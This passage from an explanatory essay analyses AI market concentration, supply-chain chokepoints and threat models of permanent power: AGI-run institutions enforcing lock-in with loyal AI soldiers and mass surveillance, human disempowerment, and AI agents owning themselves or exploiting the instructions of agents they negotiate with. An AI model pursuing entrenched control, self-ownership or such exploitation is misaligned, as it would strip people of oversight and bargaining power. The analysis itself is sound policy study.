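Market shares seem to have spread out too. According to the 2024 draft, products built on OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023. Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. OpenAI's 69% alone would have contributed 4,761. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for usage of leading models near 1,150, about what nine equal firms would score.

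These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 share counts money and Akimitsu's index counts usage, including a lot of cheap work. If the index counted spending instead, Anthropic's 61% share on Vercel's gateway would alone add more than 3,700 points. AI has more suppliers than it did in 2023, but most of the money may still go to a few of them.

### Leaders that last seven weeks

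Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines test results into an index of what AI models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The leading model has changed 17 times since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. The median time in first place was about seven weeks.

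This count includes cases where a developer replaced its own leading model, so companies have changed places less often than leading models have. Still, rapid turnover weakens the case that AI development is a natural monopoly. A railway company can rely on its track for decades, but an AI developer has to pay its largest fixed cost again every time it trains a new model.

Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Several leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, are open-weight, so the gap roughly indicates how long users must wait for a similar model that they can download and keep. It doesn't measure that wait directly, because Chinese companies also make closed models and other countries make open ones.

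How much power a seven-month lead gives a developer depends on what the customer needs. Suppose the leading model is worth 10 a month more to the insurer than the best open one, and an open model will match today's leader in seven months. If the insurer only needs today's quality, waiting costs it 70, so the leading developer can't charge it more than that for the lead. But an army or a cybersecurity team needs to keep up with opponents, who will have better models by then. Relying on open models could leave it at a disadvantage for as long as they lag behind the leader.

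The same lag also matters more if progress speeds up. If some measure of capability doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind is at half the leader's level. If it doubles every month, the same follower is at less than 1% of the leader's level.

Falling prices give customers better alternatives, as the recent cost cuts on Vercel's gateway suggest. A company with power over those customers could respond by buying the developer of a cheaper model. That might stop the developer's next release. If the model were open-weight, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, but it would soon fall behind newer models.

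For ordinary commercial work, this is the weakest of the five premises, because good alternatives keep appearing within months. The premise is more plausible where being slightly behind an opponent is dangerous.

### Different leaders, same computers

The leading AI developer can change every few weeks while all developers depend on the same suppliers of computing power. Akimitsu measures concentration at several stages of production and finds that it rises sharply further up the supply chain. The last column of the table converts each concentration score into the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

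| Stage | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Usage of leading models | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The cloud score looks low partly because it covers all cloud computing, not just AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026.

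These suppliers have more power to stop production than to raise its cost. If a metal accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in the metal's price raises that cost by less than 1%. But without the metal, the manufacturer might not be able to make the chip. Akimitsu adds that competition regulators can't do much about the most concentrated stages, because those stages are under foreign or state control.

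This is a good reply to the claim that the turnover of models proves power in AI is dispersed. But the only maker of an essential machine still needs customers, and it can't train a model or run a data centre with that machine alone. Several companies could each halt the industry without any of them being able to run it. New capacity could also reduce the concentration. Akimitsu finds that mineral refining is more concentrated than mineral reserves, so the concentration comes mostly from where people have built plants.

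A government may be able to combine what different companies own. If the US government can give orders to every American developer, a foreign ministry that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic still depends on Washington. In Epoch's data, only American companies have held the frontier since 2023. The premise that power has few holders is therefore stronger if the holders are states rather than companies.

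### Governments that could refuse to enforce

A company's power over its customers depends partly on rights that governments can change or abolish. From January 2027, the EU will ban charges for switching cloud providers. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned a law that punished workers for leaving while in debt, and the Soviet government refused to repay the Tsar's bonds. A government can also tax a company, break it up or seize its data centres. Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that regulators might need to treat the developers of the most advanced models like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access.

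Companies can use their money to discourage governments from doing any of this. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which influenced public policy and public attitudes for decades. A government that relies on a company's AI also has a practical reason to hesitate. For example, a cabinet that wants to break up the supplier whose software processes the country's taxes has to consider that the reform could disrupt a year's tax collection. That risk may protect the supplier even if it doesn't lobby anyone.

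If a government seizes the largest developer, the developer's power may just pass to the government. Customers would depend on the same machines as before, but the new owner would also have an army and a police force. The legal powers of governments are therefore a good reason to doubt that a company could rule permanently, but they don't prevent a government from doing so.

### Institutions that need not decay

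Every institution so far has depended on people who die, change their minds or disobey. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could end this dependence. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution with AGI, the institution could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years.

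The institution would have to keep an exact record of its goal. A written constitution leaves gaps, and its writers can't explain what they meant after they die. An AI system could learn the founders' wishes in great detail, and the institution could store it and run it whenever a difficult case arose.

Digital error correction would protect the stored system from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of an error each year, and the institution repairs the copies annually. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies and about once in 100,000 years with five. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would need copies in many places.

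Even with error correction, an AI system can change its goals because of something it has learned. Proposed safeguards include restarting an unchanged copy for important decisions, asking several copies to decide separately, and having AI systems supervise one another. A very cautious institution could also forbid subjects such as philosophy that might change its values, or even halt technological progress.

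Loyal AI systems could also replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise join a rebellion or refuse to stop one. They could watch the population too, though this would have been far too expensive at the 2022 prices quoted by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Renting eight Nvidia chips, with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person constantly for a year would have cost about $88,000, and watching everyone about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the size of the world economy. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years, the annual cost per person would be over $14,000 at the slowest rate and about $300 at the fastest. They also think much less surveillance might be enough.

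They claim only that such an institution is feasible and don't estimate how likely anyone is to build one. It would require AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal, which developers don't yet know how to make. The three are less certain about this part of the argument than about preserving information. They also assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance before it begins to defend itself.

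Commercial ties can't provide that dominance. Even a company that supplied all the world's AI could demand no more from its customers than they would lose by leaving, and a government could arrest its directors. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*, by contrast, can keep people under its control even if they would rather leave.

Commercial ties could still help someone build such an institution by bringing in money, putting a company's AI inside ministries and armies, and letting the company deny computing power to rivals. But a company that openly sought military dominance would give its government and its customers a very strong reason to leave despite the switching costs.

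### From ten years to a thousand

A ruler could start with temporary control and make it permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a world government secure for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in its first 10 years, and the same chance in each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before. After seven periods, or 1,270 years, it would have a 48% chance of still being in power, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halved each period, from 10% to 5% and so on, the government would have an 81% chance of never losing power. The conclusion therefore depends on whether power becomes safer the longer someone holds it.

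The commercial evidence mostly suggests that these ties do not make concentrated power last. Microsoft, for example, lost part of its control over OpenAI in each major renegotiation from 2025 on, despite its money and early lead.

MacAskill would answer that past change is poor evidence about a future with AGI. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. People who control AGI might live indefinitely or choose the values of the beings who come after them. Technology would also cause fewer upheavals once people had made most possible discoveries. And if AI speeds up its own development enough, even a small lead could become decisive, as in the example where a seven-month lag leaves the follower with less than 1% of the leader's capability.

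MacAskill uses *persistent path dependence* for an effect that could easily have gone otherwise and that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. Economists such as Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies, had much shorter effects in mind. MacAskill isn't confident that anything will have such an effect this century, but he thinks it reasonably likely. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that AI sets off an explosion of progress within ten years at more than one in three.

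A reader of that summary asks whether several immortal institutions with different values would keep competing. They might, which would keep the future open for longer. But MacAskill also considers a world in which territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. Several rivals could then each keep what they had indefinitely, even if none of them ruled the world.

The rapid turnover since 2024 is good evidence that nobody has locked in control of AI models yet. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after AGI, and the argument for lock-in at that point depends on technologies that nobody has built.

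### When the holder no longer needs people

People could lose power without anyone planning to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers get most of their money from working. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal.

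The exit condition in the first section covers only what the dependent party would lose if the relationship ended, but the holder's loss matters too. Suppose a company would lose 50 by replacing its staff, including the cost of finding and training others. Together, the staff could demand up to 50 more before the company did better without them. If AI could do the same work for the same money, and replacing the staff cost nothing, they could demand nothing more, even though they might lose as much as before by leaving. In Emerson's terms, the staff would have lost their power over the company while the company kept its power over them.

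Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a *rentier state*, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite and give less attention to everyone else. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil money, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. A government that got most of its income from taxing AI companies, and used AI for its police and army, would need its citizens even less than an oil state does.

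A holder that doesn't need people's labour also has less reason to make them work. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers pay for coercion because labour is valuable to them. If labour became worthless, people might be neglected more than exploited. They could even keep their wealth and live comfortably while steadily losing influence over what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*.

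AI companies haven't reached this point, because they need paying customers and most customers get their money from work. Voters could also tax AI profits and share out the proceeds while they still have enough influence to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, so that as people lose power in one area, they find it harder to keep it in another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

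The argument from human redundancy is mostly conceptual, and its best evidence comes from rentier states. But it raises a risk that ordinary studies of switching costs leave out. Today, a customer who can't leave a supplier can usually complain, strike, vote or find a sympathetic official. If AI did the work and the enforcing, these options could all become less effective, even if the cost of changing supplier stayed the same.

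### AI agents on both sides of a tie

An AI agent can be the dependent party too. It needs computers to run on and a copy of its learned parameters, or *weights*. Suppose an agent earns 100 a month for its owner and pays 40 for computing. If it can move to another host that charges 45, its current host can't charge much more than 45 plus the cost of moving. If the current host has the only copy of the weights, the agent can't move, and the host can charge nearly 100.

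The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems make contracts and own property, partly so that they would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. An agent with these rights could save money and perhaps pay another company to host it. But money wouldn't help much if the only company able to run the agent could still switch it off. To give agents a real alternative to that company, the law would also have to give them some right to a copy of their weights or to continued access to computing power.

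Such rights could also create long-lived holders. An agent that never died could save 100 at 2% above inflation and have about 5,200 in today's money after two centuries. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. If so, no human owner would inherit or spend the money. Lawmakers might want to extend something like the rules against perpetuities to agents.

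Agents can also tie people to suppliers without having rights of their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to let AI choose more of their suppliers. If the insurer authorises an agent to buy computing and the agent signs a three-year contract, the insurer normally has to pay for all three years, even if it shuts the agent down the next day. If an agent signs dozens of small contracts with different end dates, there could be no single date on which the insurer is free to move everything to another supplier.

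The agent might also run on a model from the company it is negotiating with. If that company can read the agent's instructions, it may learn the most the insurer is willing to pay and ask for that amount. The insurer could protect itself by running its purchasing agent on another company's model, limiting how long the contracts the agent signs can last, and requiring a person to approve anything that would outlast the agent.
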